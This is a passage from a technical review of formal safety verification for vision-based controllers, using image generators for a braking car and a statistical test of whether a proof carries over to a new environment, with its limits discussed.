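| GAN, greyscale | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Stochastic world model, colour | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The first two rows use the same GAN, so it is the new verifier that made it possible to decide every greyscale cell. It first searches for failures by simulation, then computes which states the car could reach from its starting states. Where this is too imprecise, it also works backwards from the collision to find the states that could lead to it, and shows that the two sets do not overlap. The backward analysis decided 3,774 cells, more than any other part of the proof.

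The GAN for colour images has 3.86 million parameters, and the resulting problem did not fit in the memory of the team's GPU. The world model made the colour version tractable with only 29,000 parameters, and it reproduced unseen frames more accurately than the GAN. The team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

The verifier marks many cells as unsafe, but most of them are weak evidence against the controller. Under the benchmark's equations, full braking slows the car at about 7.9 m/s², so no controller could avoid the obstacle from roughly 32% of the starting area. The verifier also marks a whole cell as unsafe if it finds one failing run.

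For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues had to replace the attention network that estimates distance in the original benchmark, a type that is hard to bound, with a simpler convolutional network. In ten GPU-hours, their method proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's average distance error was 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the convolutional network. An engineer who needs a proof may therefore have to accept less accurate perception.

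The team states that no formal guarantee relates the generated images to the camera. They trained and tested on simulated frames and measured average similarity, but a proof requires a bound on the worst-case error. The proof also doesn't cover conditions outside the chosen range, such as a dirty lens when the range includes only lighting.

### Testing whether a new environment fits

A bound or an image generator that is accurate in one environment may be wrong in another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) combines a proof for one environment with a statistical test of whether the proof still applies in a new one.

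One approach divides the physical state space into tiles, places the machine in each tile, and records the perception system's estimates. If the estimate is one tile too far for 10 of 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of this error runs from about 5% to 18%. The intervals for all tiles, together with the known controller and dynamics, form an interval MDP, a type of model that robust shields also use. A probabilistic model checker then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with the intervals.

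For a new environment, such as the same road in rain, the engineer collects pairs of true and estimated states. Bayes' rule turns these into a distribution over the new error probabilities. The share of this distribution that lies inside the old intervals is the confidence that the old model still fits. If 30 of 100 images in the rain led to an estimate one tile too far, nearly all of the distribution for that error would lie above 18%, and the confidence would be close to zero.

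In the first case study, an agent has to reach a target without hitting two barriers, and its estimates of the target's position have random errors. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates for each, model checking guaranteed a success probability of at least 69% from the far corner and 84% from a point near the target. In four test datasets from the same environment, the agent always succeeded, and the confidence that the model fitted was 65% to 78%. Peper and colleagues then shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units in ten other environments. The success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was zero in all ten.

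This separation is perfect, but the shifted cases were easy to recognise. The team counted an environment as different only if its success rate was clearly below 58%, the lowest rate the model allowed. They left out shifts between 0 and 2.45 units because they could not label them conclusively. The experiment therefore does not show whether the test detects a moderate change, such as one that reduces success from 100% to 80%.

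Tile size also strongly affects the guarantee. In one comparison, the guaranteed probability of success for the same agent and sensor was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide, 69.5% at 0.75 units and 99.98% at 0.5 units. A low guarantee may therefore result from a coarse model rather than an unsafe agent.

In the second case study, a network estimates a car's position from noisy images as the car tries to climb out of a valley. The model checker guaranteed a 99.91% chance of reaching the top within 200 steps from two starting states. In both, the car was already moving fast towards the goal and would reach it in about four steps at that speed, so perception errors had little time to affect the outcome.

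The combined theorem applies to the most conservative form of the test, which takes the lowest confidence over all tiles, but the experiments report the median because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate. The median can stay high even if the new environment violates the intervals in almost half the tiles, and those could be the ones next to the barrier. The published procedure also divides the permitted 5% error among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles, so it is unclear whether all the intervals hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

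### What a hand-specified state rules out

All these repairs keep known equations of motion and a physical state specified by a person, so only the link between the state and the image is learned. An engineer can therefore define failure with a formula, such as a distance of zero, without needing a classifier to recognise it.

Tracking the physical state also helps when the encoder maps different physical states to the same latent state. If the controller's encoder drops the cart's speed, a verifier that tracks both distance and speed can still find a crash that a certificate computed on the latent state alone could miss. A learned encoder therefore doesn't in itself prevent verification, provided someone can describe the physical system around it.

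For many tasks, such as lifting an open bag of sweets, nobody can list all the relevant variables. Even for a car, the list may be incomplete. A generator trained on a road with one obstacle never produces an image of a pedestrian, so the proof does not cover what the controller would do if a pedestrian appeared.

Computing time also limits how long the list can be. The greyscale braking task has two variables and took about six minutes of GPU time per cell. At that rate, four variables at the same resolution would give 100 million cells and take about 10 million GPU-hours. Better splitting can avoid much of this work, but much can remain undecided, as in the braking task with four variables.

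Agents that plan with a latent world model are harder to verify for two further reasons. The controllers in the image-generator studies react to the current image, sometimes with a measured speed, whereas an agent like Dreamer also carries a memory from step to step. The verifier would have to treat that memory as part of the state, which could add hundreds of variables. And if the agent plans by searching through action sequences, the verifier would have to bound the result of the whole optimisation at every step, not just the output of a single network.
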